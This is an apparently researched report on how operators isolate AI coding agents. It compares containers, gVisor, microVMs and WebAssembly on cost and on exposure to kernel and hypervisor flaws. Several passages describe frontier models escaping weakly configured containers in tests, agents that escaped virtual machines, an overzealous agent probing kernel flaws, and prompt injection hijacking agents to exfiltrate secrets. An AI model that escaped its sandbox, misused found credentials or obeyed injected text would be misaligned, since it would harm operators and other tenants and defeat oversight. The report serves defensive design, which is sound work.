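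Few operators want to build disk images and guest kernels themselves. Kata Containers hides most of this work behind the usual container interface. When an operator requests a container through Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines, Kata starts a virtual machine and runs the container inside it. The container's restrictions still apply to the settings file, but the guest kernel enforces them. Kata works with several virtual machine monitors, and version 4.0, released in 2026, has a new default runtime written in the memory-safe language Rust, according to Cloud Native Now's *Rust Rewrite Readies Kata Containers for Agent Sandboxing*.

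Kata's main practical obstacle is hardware. A cloud server is often a virtual machine already, and it may not let customers use the processor's virtualization features. The trade publication The Stack reports that running Kata on Amazon's managed Kubernetes service means renting whole physical machines. The documentation for Agent Sandbox, a Kubernetes project for running agents, suggests gVisor for operators who want isolation without that hardware requirement. PVM, a newer alternative, runs virtual machines without the processor's virtualization features. Xu Wang demonstrated it with Kata on Amazon's service in *A Sandbox Service Built on Kata and PVM* (2026). In his setup, one process does the work of Kata's runtime and monitor, which saves some memory in each sandbox.

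Docker Sandboxes applies the same idea to developers' own computers. Each session gets a microVM with its own kernel and its own copy of Docker. The separate copy is included because coding agents often need to build and start containers, and doing that inside an ordinary container requires privileges that weaken its isolation. Docker's *Why MicroVMs* (2026) explains that Firecracker runs only on Linux, so the company wrote a new monitor that uses the hypervisors built into macOS, Windows and Linux.

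Docker claims that this leaves "no tradeoff" and that sandboxes start almost instantly, but it gives no measurements. Docker is right that developers avoid sandboxes that get in their way. In an informal survey of 68 coding-agent users, *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) found that fewer than 40% ran their agents in a sandbox, and file sharing was one of the complaints.

Linux users can get much the same result with existing tools. Fedora Magazine's *Sandbox AI coding agents with microVMs on Fedora Linux* shows how to run a container image as a microVM by changing one option. It notes that the default memory is too small for a coding agent, and that the microVM ignores the user account set in the image and starts as administrator. It also warns that the microVM isn't a perfect boundary and recommends a full or cloud virtual machine for dangerous software.

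### WebAssembly

WebAssembly is a compact program format that a runtime, such as the one in a web browser, translates into machine code. A WebAssembly program can't make system calls itself. To open the settings file, it has to call a function the runtime provides, and the runtime can limit that function to directories the operator has chosen. The runtime, an ordinary host process in user mode, then makes the real system call. Security therefore depends on the runtime translating the program correctly and checking every request, and on the host kernel that handles the call.

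A WebAssembly runtime suits a small tool such as a code formatter but not a general coding agent, because developers have to compile programs specially for WebAssembly, and many programs depend on features it lacks. Docker points out that an agent in such a runtime can't install system packages or run arbitrary shell commands. It also argues that V8, Chrome's JavaScript and WebAssembly engine, has security bugs more often than mature hypervisors do. Docker sells a competing design, but the compatibility limit is real regardless.

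### How much does each design slow the agent down?

*Goldilocks Isolation* (2025) timed most of these designs. It also presents Edera's own sandbox, which competes most directly with Kata and Firecracker, so the slow results for those two deserve some caution. Wang and Zheng timed Sandlock and Docker on a laptop-class processor and found Docker about 44 times slower to start, which works out to roughly 0.26 seconds for Docker. The table combines these results with Maiti's estimates for gVisor. The researchers used different machines and tests, so small differences between rows mean little.

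| Design | Start time | Memory added to the agent's programs | Work with many system calls | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process-level tool (Sandlock) | 0.006 s | A small supervisor | Redis, a database, ran at full speed | Common build tools work once they can use their temporary directories |
| Container (Docker) | 0.26–0.57 s | Very little | Redis ran at about 76% of full speed | Most Linux software; running Docker inside needs extra privileges |
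| gVisor | 0.68 s | The Sentry and the Gofer | Sequential reads take about 20–40% longer | Some system calls are missing |
| Kata Containers | 1.9 s | A guest kernel and a monitor | Little cost within the guest, more for disk and network | Most Linux software; usually needs virtualization hardware |
| Firecracker | 2.4 s | A guest kernel and a monitor | Little cost within the guest, more for disk and network | Most Linux software, but no shared folders |
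| WebAssembly | Very short | The runtime and the program's own memory | Every request goes through the runtime | Only programs compiled for it; no general shell |

The figures people still often quote for Firecracker, about 125 milliseconds to start and 5 MiB of memory, come from the 2020 paper that introduced it. The start time covers a stripped-down guest reaching its first program, while a working sandbox also needs disks, a network and a fuller system. The 5 MiB is the monitor's own overhead and excludes the guest's memory. A post on Docker's website warns against applying either figure to Docker Sandboxes, which it describes as starting "in seconds".

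Whether two seconds matters depends on how often the operator starts a sandbox. On DeepSeek's platform, half of all microVMs last longer than 15.5 minutes, and a 2.4-second start is about 0.3% of that. But an agent may run dozens of commands a minute. If each command needed a new microVM, the agent would spend most of its time waiting, so a tool like Sandlock is far more practical for isolating each command.

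Downloading a sandbox's files can also take longer than starting it. Huang and colleagues launched 8,192 containers across ten machines. The job took over an hour when each machine downloaded complete images first, but about 35 minutes when containers fetched only the parts they used. Programs typically read only 4 to 13% of their image. An operator who gives up a separate kernel to save a second or two may save more time by reducing the download instead.

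Other workloads on the same host can also slow an agent down. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) ran a program that repeatedly requested memory, and added a competing workload every ten minutes until there were seven. Ordinary containers and gVisor slowed down as the load grew because they were competing for the same locks in the host kernel. The Firecracker guest took longer at the start, when it obtained its memory from the host, but then ran at a steady speed. This is a separate argument for microVMs for operators who promise customers consistent performance.

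### How much memory do 1,000 idle sandboxes need?

Agents spend much of their time waiting for the model. About 90% of DeepSeek's sandboxes use no more than 5% of the processor capacity they request, so many can share one processor. Memory is harder to share, because a waiting sandbox must keep its files and programs ready for the next command.

DeepSeek's figures give a rough upper limit on the average memory use of a container or microVM. The company reports about 250 TB of memory across nearly 160 machines, or about 1.56 TB each, and has run at least 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs on one machine. If all its machines are alike, the average container used at most about 0.49 GB and the average microVM at most about 1.95 GB.

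This makes a separate kernel look four times as expensive, which is probably too pessimistic. The machines may not have been full, and DeepSeek uses microVMs for heavier tasks such as operating a graphical desktop. A calculation with the same task in every sandbox gives a better idea of the isolation cost. Suppose that:

- each idle sandbox has 200 MB of programs that must stay in memory
- each sandbox earlier ran a test suite that used another 1 GB and has now finished
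- a container adds 5 MB, gVisor 50 MB and a microVM 105 MB (5 MB for the monitor and 100 MB for the guest's kernel and system services)
- sandboxes don't share memory, and the host doesn't move any of it to disk

The 200 MB, the 1 GB and the overheads are round assumptions, not measurements. For 1,000 sandboxes they give:

| Design | Total memory |
|---|---|
| Containers | 205 GB |
| gVisor | 250 GB |
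| MicroVMs, if the host recovers the test suite's memory | 305 GB |
| MicroVMs, if the host recovers none of it | 1,305 GB |

(A thousand WebAssembly tools at 10 MB each would need only 10 GB, but they couldn't do the same job.)

On these assumptions, separate kernels use 100 GB more memory than containers, while failing to recover unused memory wastes ten times that amount. When a program in a container exits, the host kernel can reuse its memory immediately. In a microVM, the guest kernel marks the memory as free but doesn't notify the host, which keeps it reserved.

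A guest can report its free memory to the host, usually in blocks of 2 MB. If one small piece of a block is still in use, the host can't recover the rest without slowing the guest. *Tide* (Wu, Liao and Gu, 2026) avoids this by giving the harness and each tool separate blocks, so that a tool's blocks are entirely free when the tool exits. It also moves the harness's memory to disk during long waits. In tests with three coding agents, it reduced the memory in use by 34 to 45% compared with ordinary reporting, and increased running time by 1 to 5%. The tests covered only six tasks, with one recorded run per agent on each, so savings on a large service could be quite different.

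MicroVMs can also waste memory when the host and every guest each keep a copy of the same file data. DeepSeek cut peak memory use by 40% in a test by letting its microVMs share one read-only copy. But all those microVMs belong to one company. An operator hosting mutually hostile customers would have to reconsider whether guests should share anything.

Some operators promise sandboxes more memory than their hosts have and hope that the sandboxes don't all need it at once. *TenonAgent* (2026) tested this on hosts with 8 to 16 GB of memory. A system that started Firecracker sandboxes without regulating their memory use completed only 20 to 70% of its attempts, because the hosts ran out of memory. TenonAgent avoids this by controlling which sandboxes stay in memory and which may run.

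During long waits, an operator can free almost all of the memory a microVM uses by saving its state to disk and shutting it down. DeepSeek does this when it interrupts a training job, then restores each microVM when the next request arrives. This would work for an agent that waits overnight for a person to review its code. It is less useful when the model replies in a few seconds, since saving and restoring the sandbox could take longer than the wait.

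## Should every tenant have its own kernel?

Tenants in ordinary containers on the same machine share one kernel. A tenant who finds an exploitable flaw in it may be able to take over the machine and read everyone else's files, memory and credentials. If each tenant has its own kernel, the same flaw gives the attacker control of a kernel that serves nobody else. The case for requiring separate kernels is strong if such flaws are common, stay unpatched long enough to exploit, and are far rarer in hypervisors.

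The damage can also go beyond one machine. Zenla of Edera told LinuxInsider that the secrets on a single machine often lead to a takeover of the whole cluster.

### The flaws of 2025 and 2026

The security company Depthfirst counted 5,976 Linux kernel vulnerabilities published since the start of 2026, according to Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries*. That count is a poor measure of the danger because it includes flaws in drivers and features that a container can't reach. The flaws in the table matter more to an operator because most of them give a program root (full administrator rights) or let it escape its container.

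| Flaw | Layer that failed | Consequence | Would a separate kernel contain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three runc flaws, November 2025 | Container runtime | A malicious container could reach the host | Yes, if runc runs inside the guest |
| CVE-2026-23111, fixed in February 2026 | Kernel firewall code | Root and container escape | Yes |
| Copy Fail, April 2026 | Kernel cryptography code | Root, and harm to other containers | Yes |
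| Dirty Frag and its variant Fragnesia, May 2026 | Kernel network code | Root | Yes |
| CVE-2026-72018, patched in July 2026 | Kernel code for communication between virtual machines | Root, for programs that already have network administration rights | Yes |
| CVE-2026-80521, fixed in August 2026 | Kernel code for local connections between programs | Container escape with root on the host | Yes |
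| TCP flaw, October 2026 | Kernel network code | Root for a remote attacker, on servers that use multipath TCP | Yes, if the host itself accepts no such connections |
| "PwnEscape", autumn 2026 | Host kernel code that handles packets from virtual machines | A guest could read the host's memory | No |

Most of the answers in the last column follow from the design, because only one tenant uses a microVM's kernel. The exception is the last row, which concerns a flaw that had been in the Linux kernel since 2008. *Kritische Sicherheitslücke im Linux-Kernel*, a German news report by Gerke, describes how a researcher found it during a contest to break out of the cloud company Vercel's sandboxes. Vercel (2026) gives each sandbox its own microVM and guest kernel, but the host's kernel still has to handle the packets that guests send.

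Small mistakes can cause this kind of trouble. CVE-2026-23111 came from one wrong character (Fadilpašić, 2026, *A single character could be enough to let hackers crack your Linux*). Reviewers had largely ignored the code behind CVE-2026-72018 because it used to run only on IBM mainframes. A later change made it reachable on ordinary machines, and an AI system built by the security company XBOW found the flaw. The next update may likewise expose kernel code that an operator had considered too obscure to matter.

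The sources cover 2025 in less detail. Besides the runc flaws, rahalkar.dev's *Breaking Isolation Boundaries* (2026) lists a flaw in the kernel's code for vsock, the channel between a virtual machine and its host. Guests and hosts both run this code, so whether a separate kernel would help depends on which copy the attacker could exploit.

On machines with graphics processors (GPUs), the GPU driver is another large body of privileged code. Zenla says that many of these drivers are closed-source and run with full kernel privileges, so a bug in one can expose all of the host's memory. Containers that use a GPU normally rely on the host's driver, and the tools that connect them to it also run on the host. A separate kernel contains a driver flaw only if the driver runs inside the guest, which requires giving the guest direct access to the GPU. Zenla thinks GPU isolation is about ten years behind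 processor isolation. She names no particular flaw, and Edera sells a product for this problem, so her account is a reason for caution but adds no documented flaw to the record.

### How long the flaws stay open

A flaw is most useful to attackers between the day they learn of it and the day the operator installs a fix. Operators control only part of that period, because the kernel's developers publish a fix before distributions such as Ubuntu and Red Hat Enterprise Linux copy it into the versions their customers run. In the meantime, anyone can study the published fix and work out what it repairs.

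The Copy Fail flaw had been in the kernel since 2017. Sysdig, a security company, dates the fix to early April 2026, and researchers announced the flaw on 29 April. Docker found that most distributions still had no fix ready by then. Its engineers tried to protect users through Docker's own software, but their first attempt broke 32-bit programs. The Dirty Frag flaw was worse because, as Wiz's *Dirty Frag* reported, an exploit was public when no official patch existed.

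The kernel's developers published a fix for CVE-2026-80521 on 6 August. The Hacker News' *Exploit Released for Unpatched Ubuntu Linux Flaw Enabling Host-Root Container Escape* (2026) reported that exploit code followed on 22 September, 47 days later, and that Ubuntu had not yet shipped the fix for any affected release. An operator who installed every Ubuntu update on the day it came out would still have been exposed. Ubuntu and Red Hat Enterprise Linux also lacked fixes for the October flaw when The Hacker News' *Linux Kernel TCP Flaw With 9.8 CVSS Score Affects Ubuntu, Red Hat* (2026) appeared, and Anthropic says it exploited that flaw to run commands as root.

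The delay doesn't always cause harm. The developers fixed CVE-2026-23111 on 5 February, and a full description of how to exploit it came out on 8 June, according to Root.cz's *Chyba v nf_tables způsobená jedním vykřičníkem umožňuje získat roota*. Four months is plenty of time for an operator who patches regularly to install the fix, provided the distribution has supplied it.

Separate kernels also make patching less disruptive. Replacing a shared kernel usually means restarting every workload on the machine, which gives operators a reason to delay. When each workload has its own kernel, the operator can update that kernel the next time the workload starts. The host still needs its own patches, and those still interrupt every workload.

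### Why the comparison is k with h

Let k be the chance that an attacker who arrives at a random moment finds a usable, unpatched flaw in the shared kernel of a container host. Let h be the chance that the attacker finds a usable flaw for escaping a virtual machine to its host, whether in the hypervisor, the monitor or any other host code that handles the guest's requests.

E2B, a hosted sandbox service, says that an attacker in a microVM would need an escape from Firecracker on top of the kernel bug. If that were true, and the two kinds of flaw were independent, the attacker's chance of success would be k × h, where k is the chance of having a kernel bug and h is the chance of having a Firecracker escape. With k at 10% and h at 1% (both numbers are only illustrations), the chance would be 0.1%, a hundredth of the 10% chance in a container.

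But a hostile tenant can skip the first step if it has root inside the guest, because root already controls the guest's kernel. Operators often give coding agents root there so that they can install software. NVD's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) describes a Firecracker flaw that is exploited by an attacker with root in the guest. So the operator should compare k with h, 10% with 1%. A separate kernel still makes this operator ten times safer, which is a large improvement, but a vendor who multiplies the two numbers overstates it by a factor of ten.

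The product is a more accurate estimate for an attacker without root, such as someone who has hijacked an agent that runs under an ordinary user account. Even then, the two chances aren't independent. If the hypervisor is KVM, an operator who is slow to patch the host's Linux kernel raises both k and h.

The same calculation can include patching speed. Suppose usable flaws turn up at random, on average every T days, and the operator takes w days to close each one. The chance that at least one is open at any given moment is 1 − e^(−w/T). The table uses invented values of T, 60 days for the shared kernel and 600 days for the hypervisor and monitor. The 600-day value is a guess, and the 60-day value assumes flaws are less frequent than in the record above, which has seven kernel flaws between February and October, not counting PwnEscape.

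| Days to close a flaw | k (containers) | h (microVMs) | k × h (the mistaken figure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.9% | 0.5% | 0.02% |
| 30 | 39% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 60 | 63% | 9.5% | 6.0% |

On these numbers, an operator who runs containers and patches flaws within 3 days is as safe as one who runs microVMs and takes 30 days. Fast patching could therefore replace a separate kernel, but not when the distribution takes more than 47 days to supply the patch. A microVM operator may have to wait just as long for the patch, but faces less risk in the meantime.

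The number of tenants on each machine determines how many people a single break-in harms. Take a service with 10,000 tenants, 10 of them hostile and each on a different machine, and use the 30-day figures. If all 10 make an attempt at the same random moment, the average number of innocent tenants exposed is:

| Design | 10 tenants per machine | 100 tenants per machine |
|---|---|---|
| Containers | 35 | 390 |
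| MicroVMs | 4 | 48 |

Here a container service with 10 tenants per machine does slightly better than a microVM service with 100. An operator who adopts microVMs but puts ten times as many tenants on each machine loses the improvement. Outcomes would also be more uneven than the averages suggest, because all the machines probably run the same kernel version. On most days the attackers would expose nobody, but when an attack worked, it would expose all 990 neighbours at once.

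Spreading tenants out wastes hardware and is a limited defence, because if accounts are cheap, an attacker can open hundreds and land on many machines. But the calculation shows why Zenla worries about services with thousands of sessions at once, where, as she puts it, every tenant becomes another attacker against the same kernel.

The value of h matters most here, and it depends on which hypervisor the operator uses and how well they restrict it. If h were close to k, most of the security argument for separate kernels would disappear. Ed Woodruff, a security engineer quoted by Cybernews, believes the Linux kernel has orders of magnitude more vulnerabilities than hypervisors do. That is an expert's impression, but it fits the difference in code size.

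### Can hardening keep a shared kernel safe?

An operator might hope to keep the shared kernel and add enough restrictions around it. Red Hat (2026), which sells the container platform OpenShift, tested Copy Fail against it in May. The engineer who ran the test warned that default controls probably wouldn't stop the flaw. In a follow-up post on Red Hat's site, however, the engineer reported getting root inside the container almost immediately but failing to reach the host. By then, four serious flaws of a similar kind had come out in about two weeks.

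In July, Red Hat (2026) published another test of Copy Fail, with a worse result. This time the container ran inside OpenShell, an NVIDIA tool that adds Landlock rules, a seccomp filter and a network proxy. With all three on, the flaw still let the container change a harmless test file that a second container on the same machine could see. Red Hat labels this result "host compromised", which overstates it, because nobody took over the host.

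The two trials tested different things, so both results can be right. Hardening may protect the host while leaving other tenants exposed, and on shared infrastructure the operator has promised to protect those tenants. However, the second container came from the same image as the first, and containers with no files in common wouldn't have been open to this particular effect.

Red Hat repeated the July attack in a container with its own kernel, using Kata Containers, and the attack failed. The way Kata supplies files stopped it inside the guest, so the experiment did not test the boundary between guest and host. Red Hat argues from the architecture that this boundary would have stopped the attack anyway, and that argument is sound for Copy Fail.

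AI models are another reason to distrust a shared kernel. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* that frontier models, when told to try, frequently escaped from weakly configured containers. The full paper, *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026), uses 18 scenarios: 4 in the software that manages containers across machines, 8 in the container runtime and 6 in the kernel.

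Edera's *Container Escape Benchmark*, the test that *The Sandboxing Manifesto* cites, applies the same 18 scenarios to Edera's own sandbox. Edera ran 14 of them on a live cluster and judged the other 4 from the sandbox's architecture. It started with the worst configuration it could request, with every privilege granted. By its count, the sandbox blocked 16 scenarios and reduced the harm from one more. The last succeeded because the configuration gave the sandbox access to the host's files. Edera says its sandbox isolates the workload but not "the configuration that created it", and tells operators to forbid such access.

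This is a vendor's test of its own product, and the design favours the product. The scenarios come from a container benchmark, and several depend on something that Edera's sandbox doesn't contain, such as runc or an old kernel. An up-to-date container host would also pass the scenarios that need an old kernel. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), a comparison of sandbox products, leaves out such replays of known flaws on the grounds that the architecture decides most of the results in advance, which makes them trivial.

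Edera also claims that the rate at which models escape falls from about half to zero. The figure of about half comes from tests with models, but the zero is what Edera expects from its own run through the scenarios. In a more informative trial, Edera gave Claude Opus 4.6 root in a sandbox, along with documentation and help, and asked it to find a new way out. The model worked for days without succeeding. That shows h isn't large for this product and this attacker, though one failed attempt can't show how small it is.

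The container researchers were less alarmed than Edera. In a passage that Edera quotes, they say that correctly configured, up-to-date containers are still suitable for current models. The strongest models they tested were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Since then, AI systems have found and exploited new flaws in the kernel itself, including two in the table, so the researchers' conclusion probably no longer holds.

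### Would the effort be better spent on policy?

The best objection to the requirement is that it addresses the wrong danger. Wang and Zheng, who built Sandlock for developers' own machines, worry about an unintended deletion, a stolen private key, a connection to an attacker's server, or a build script that downloads something and runs it. All of these can happen without a kernel flaw, and an operator prevents them by limiting which files the agent can open, which hosts it can contact and which credentials it holds.

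Wang and Zheng discuss what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". An agent becomes dangerous when it can read private data, has read content from strangers and can send messages out. Giving the agent its own kernel removes none of these conditions. In July, Red Hat tested a command that a hijacked agent might run to send its secrets to a stranger's server. The container with its own kernel leaked everything, because this is ordinary traffic for a virtual machine. OpenShell blocked the transfer while running on a shared kernel.

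A policy can do more than list permitted hosts. Wang and Zheng propose splitting a task into stages with different permissions. One stage reads the untrusted content but has no network access, while another has network access but never sees that content, so a hijacked stage can't do much harm. They mention that a hijacked stage can still influence the text it passes on, and that Sandlock can't check whether the developer has divided the task sensibly.

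The incidents at Replit, Snowflake and OpenAI also support the objection, since none required a flaw in a shared kernel. A company that runs agents only for its own staff and has one engineer to spare would do well to start with permissions.

How far the objection holds for shared infrastructure depends on the threat. It holds when the threat is an agent's mistake, because agents almost never break out through a kernel by accident.

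When prompt injection hijacks an agent, policy does more to protect that agent's user than other tenants on the same kernel. The agent may run code that the attacker has chosen, and that code can attack the kernel as well as look for secrets. If the attack on the kernel succeeds, the policy that the kernel enforces can fail too.

A hostile tenant has little reason to care about the policy, because the files and credentials in the sandbox are its own. It wants what the kernel keeps out of reach, and even Wang and Zheng would use a microVM here. An overzealous agent might use a password it finds or look for a flaw in the kernel, so an operator needs both the policy and a microVM to protect against it.

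The two measures hardly conflict in practice. Red Hat's third container, which used the same image and agent as the others, ran OpenShell inside a virtual machine and stopped both attacks. According to the earlier Red Hat post that proposed this combination, neither layer interferes with the other.

That arrangement has a weakness, however, because OpenShell's proxy runs inside the guest and shares the guest's kernel with the agent. Red Hat itself warns that a kernel attack could corrupt OpenShell's enforcement. In the combined container, a flaw in the guest's kernel wouldn't expose the host, but it might let an agent without root switch off the network rules and send out the user's data. Operators can avoid this by enforcing the network rules outside the guest.

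### Does gVisor meet the requirement?

A rule that every tenant must have its own kernel does not make clear whether gVisor qualifies. Each sandbox gets its own Sentry, gVisor's user-space kernel, but all the Sentries run on one host kernel. *The Sandboxing Manifesto* rejects gVisor for that reason. Edera's *Minimal Is No Longer Enough* ranks gVisor between ordinary containers and virtual machines, and ranks Edera's own product as the safest.

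gVisor looks better under the calculation with k and h. Root in a microVM gives a tenant control over the guest's kernel, but root inside a gVisor sandbox gives no control over the Sentry. The tenant normally has to find a flaw in the Sentry and then a second one in the part of the host kernel that the Sentry can reach, so the two chances can be multiplied here. If each were 10%, the combined chance would be 1%, the same as the earlier illustration for h, even though neither layer is nearly as strong as the hypervisor.

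That estimate is optimistic. The host kernel still handles some file reads and network packets, and a flaw in that code might let an attacker bypass the Sentry. (PwnEscape was a similar flaw in the path from virtual machines to their host.) The two flaws also might not be independent.

The requirement should therefore describe what it is meant to prevent. One workable wording is that a kernel shared by several tenants must not directly carry out system calls from any tenant's program. Hardened containers and Sandlock fail this test. MicroVMs pass it, and so does gVisor for nearly all calls. An operator with unusually valuable tenants could still insist on hardware virtualization. But a minimum that excluded gVisor would exclude many services that can't get virtualization hardware, and some of those would go back to ordinary containers.

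### Tenant, session or task

The requirement also has to specify how often an operator must provide a new kernel. One kernel per tenant is enough to protect customers from one another, but deciding who counts as a tenant is difficult. If a software company rents sandboxes to run agents for its own customers, the hosting service has one account that may serve thousands of people who don't trust each other. The tenant should be the smallest party that needs protection from the rest, which in this case is each of the software company's customers.

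A kernel per session also protects a tenant's own work. Suppose a developer has one agent working on private source code and another reading public web pages. If a page hijacks the second agent and both agents share a kernel, an attacker could exploit a kernel flaw to reach the source code. E2B and Vercel both use a microVM for each sandbox, so separation at this level is commercially practical. It does use more memory, since a tenant with ten open sessions needs ten guest kernels.

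*The Sandboxing Manifesto* makes the strictest demand: "One task, one microVM, one credential." It argues that a compromise then ends when the task does. This is attractive where tasks need different credentials, as they do for NOFire's agents. It dismisses the overhead, saying that microVMs start in milliseconds and that a million fit on a server. The claimed start time is hard to reconcile with the measured times of about two seconds, and a million microVMs would need 5 TB of memory for their monitors alone, at 5 MB each.

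Much of the benefit of separating tasks comes from separating their data and credentials, which an operator can do without a new kernel for each task. A tool like Sandlock can confine each command or stage separately within one microVM. Only the guest's kernel then separates the tasks, so k applies again, but only the tenant's own work is at risk. Sharing a microVM also suits tasks that depend on each other, such as installing a library and then running the tests, which an agent needs to do in the same workspace.

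At a minimum, each tenant should have its own kernel. A new kernel for each session is a sensible default for agents that read content from strangers, and a new kernel for each task makes sense when a task holds a credential that the tenant's other tasks shouldn't be able to reach. In all these cases, the operator must never reuse a guest for another tenant to save start-up time, because the previous tenant may have had root in it and could have changed anything, including the kernel.

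## What must a hypervisor do to count as hardened?

When each tenant has its own kernel, isolation depends on the hypervisor that keeps the kernels apart. A hostile tenant with root in its guest can attack the hypervisor for as long as its account stays open. Vendors often call their hypervisors hardened without explaining what they did to harden them. A hypervisor counts as hardened if a guest can reach only a little host code, an attacker who compromises that code still doesn't control the host, and the operator fixes known flaws within days. A hypervisor that meets this standard can still leak data through the processor, so the hardware needs separate attention.

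### Four parts with one name

On a Linux host, people use "hypervisor" for at least four things, and a guest can send something to each of them.

| Part | Where it runs | What a guest can send |
|---|---|---|
| The processor's virtualization support | Hardware | Any instruction it likes; most run directly, and some cause an exit to the host |
| KVM | Host kernel mode | Exits, direct requests to the hypervisor (hypercalls) and interrupts |
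| The monitor and its emulated devices | Host user mode | Disk and network requests, and reads and writes of device settings |
| The host's network, storage and management services | Host kernel and user mode | Network packets, disk contents and messages to management programs |

The processor enforces most of the separation between guests. The guest's kernel keeps a table that translates the addresses its programs use. The processor then translates the result through a second table, which only the hypervisor can change. If the second table has no entry for another tenant's memory, the guest has no address for it. A flaw in the code that fills in this table is therefore among the most serious a hypervisor can have, because it could give a guest access to another tenant's memory.

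Sales pages tend to leave out the last row. The PwnEscape flaw was in the host kernel's packet code, so a smaller monitor wouldn't have helped.

AWS took most of this code off the main processors. It says the main parts of its Nitro System are cards that handle input and output, a security chip, and a deliberately small hypervisor. *AWS Rolls Out Nitro Sandboxes to Give Containers Their Own VM* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) quotes Mark Ryland, a security director at AWS, as saying that the hypervisor only divides up the processor and memory. Virtual networking and storage run on separate computers in the same enclosure. A flaw in a card's packet code could still expose network traffic, but the attacker would be on a different computer from the one that holds the tenants' memory.

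### What each measure limits

Removing emulated devices is the most direct form of hardening, because a guest may be able to attack a device's code even if nobody uses the device. In 2015, researchers found a flaw in the floppy drive emulated by QEMU, a widely used monitor. The flaw affected virtual machines whose owners had never asked for a floppy drive. Firecracker emulates only a handful of devices to reduce this risk.

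Writing the remaining code in a memory-safe language such as Rust prevents a common mistake, where a program reads or writes outside the memory it should be using. It doesn't prevent logic errors, and the compiler can't check some of the monitor's code because that code works directly with the guest's memory. Firecracker is written in Rust and still had the 2026 flaw that a guest with root could exploit.

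A jail limits what an attacker gains by taking over the monitor. Firecracker's jailer program gives each monitor its own directory tree and an unprivileged user account. A seccomp filter blocks the system calls that the monitor doesn't need, and it can be strict for the same reason as the filter around gVisor's Sentry. The attacker then needs a second flaw, in the part of the host kernel that the monitor can still reach. The jail doesn't protect against flaws in KVM or the host's packet code, because an attacker who exploits one is already in the host kernel.

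Shared directories need a separate rule. Sharing a directory requires a host program that takes file names and requests from the guest and acts on real host files. A mistake in that program can expose files outside the directory, and the extra code gives the guest more to attack. Virtual disks like DeepSeek's avoid both problems.

Patching hosts quickly limits how long attackers can exploit a known flaw. Patching a host interrupts every guest on it, but operators of agent sandboxes can manage this more easily than most. They can stop placing new sandboxes on the host, wait for most of the existing ones to finish, save the state of any still running, and restart. Avoiding disruption to customers is therefore a weak reason to delay a patch for a month when an operator's sandboxes are as short-lived as many of DeepSeek's.

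With signed boot, each stage of start-up checks the next stage's signature before running it, so an attacker who has altered the host's software should lose their foothold when the machine restarts. Signed boot doesn't prevent the initial attack, because a kernel with a valid signature can still have flaws.

People, as well as guests, can gain access to a host through its management services. Saidi writes in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that even the most privileged AWS staff can reach Nitro machines only through authenticated, audited interfaces, which give no access to customer workloads. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the Nitro design in 2023. Few sandbox companies could match this on their own hosts, but any of them can remove shared passwords, log every administrator's session and keep management programs off networks that guests can reach.

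### Guest-to-host flaws since 2025

Failures have occurred in every part of the stack. Agent platforms seldom use VMware's products, but the table includes them because VMware's monitor does the same jobs as the other monitors.

| Flaw | Part that failed | Consequence | Measure aimed at it |
|---|---|---|---|
| VMware communication device, March 2025 | Emulated device | A guest's administrator could run code in the monitor | Fewer devices |
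| VMware shared folders, March 2025 | File-sharing service | A guest's administrator could read the monitor's memory | No shared directories |
| VMware ESXi, March 2025 | The monitor's confinement | Code in the monitor could reach the host's kernel | Patching |
| L1TF Reloaded, 2025 | Older Intel processors and the host kernel | A guest could read another guest's memory | No shared cores, and less data within the host kernel's reach |
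| VMScape, September 2025 | Processor | A guest could read the monitor's memory | Clearing processor state between guest and monitor |
| Firecracker, CVE-2026-5747 | Monitor | Root in a guest could attack the monitor | A jail |
| PwnEscape, autumn 2026 | Host kernel's packet code | A guest could read the host's memory | Moving networking off the host |

Running the monitor in a jail is worthwhile, but an attacker may be able to escape the jail too. Three VMware flaws disclosed in March 2025 can be combined to do this. One gives an attacker control of the monitor, another lets the attacker move from the monitor into the host's kernel, and the third helps by revealing memory. Broadcom, which owns VMware, had information suggesting that attackers had already used them.

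This list is much shorter than the one for shared kernels, but fewer researchers study hypervisors, so it may omit flaws that nobody has looked for.

Hypervisor flaws were rare when only a few human specialists looked for them, but AI models may change that. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) cites cases of agents that escaped virtual machines by exploiting bugs or misconfigurations. We can't estimate any rate from those cases or from Claude's failed attempt on Edera's sandbox, but the escapes make it unwise to assume that hypervisor flaws will stay as rare.

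#### What the bounties show

Google's kvmCTF program, launched in 2024, pays for attacks on KVM. Contestants get a guest on a Google machine and try to break into the host using a previously unreported flaw. A full escape earns $250,000, the ability to write anywhere in the host's memory $100,000, and the ability to read anywhere in it $50,000. At Pwn2Own Berlin in May 2025, a contestant earned $150,000 for the first successful attack on VMware ESXi in Pwn2Own's history.

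The prizes indicate that buyers and sellers both regard an escape as difficult. They are a poor guide to a particular service's safety, because kvmCTF covers the KVM code in the host kernel, while a guest can also attack the monitor and the host's network code. A prize should also be compared with what an attacker could gain elsewhere. If an escape costs $250,000 to develop and works on 1,000 hosts with 100 tenants each before anyone notices, it costs $2.50 per tenant. An escape that is expensive to develop can therefore be cheap to use at scale, which is another reason to patch quickly and watch for hosts that behave oddly.

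### Leaks through the processor

All of this assumes that the processor keeps guests apart as the hypervisor directs. It mostly does, but some of the features that make it fast can also leak information between guests. A cache keeps recently used data close to the processor core. A branch predictor records which way a program went at earlier forks, so that the processor can start on the likely path before the right one is known. If the guess was wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in the cache, and a program that times its own memory accesses may be able to infer something about them. An attacker who uses this kind of leak, called a side channel, doesn't need a bug in KVM or the monitor, and the victim sees nothing unusual.

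VMScape, an attack that researchers at ETH Zurich published in September 2025, is a recent example. It affects AMD's Zen 1 through Zen 5 processors and Intel's Coffee Lake generation. These processors failed to separate a guest's branch predictions from the monitor's, so a guest could read the monitor's memory. On a Zen 4 machine, the researchers read about 32 bytes a second. At that rate, an attacker who has located a 32-byte encryption key could read it in about a second, but reading a gigabyte would take more than a year.

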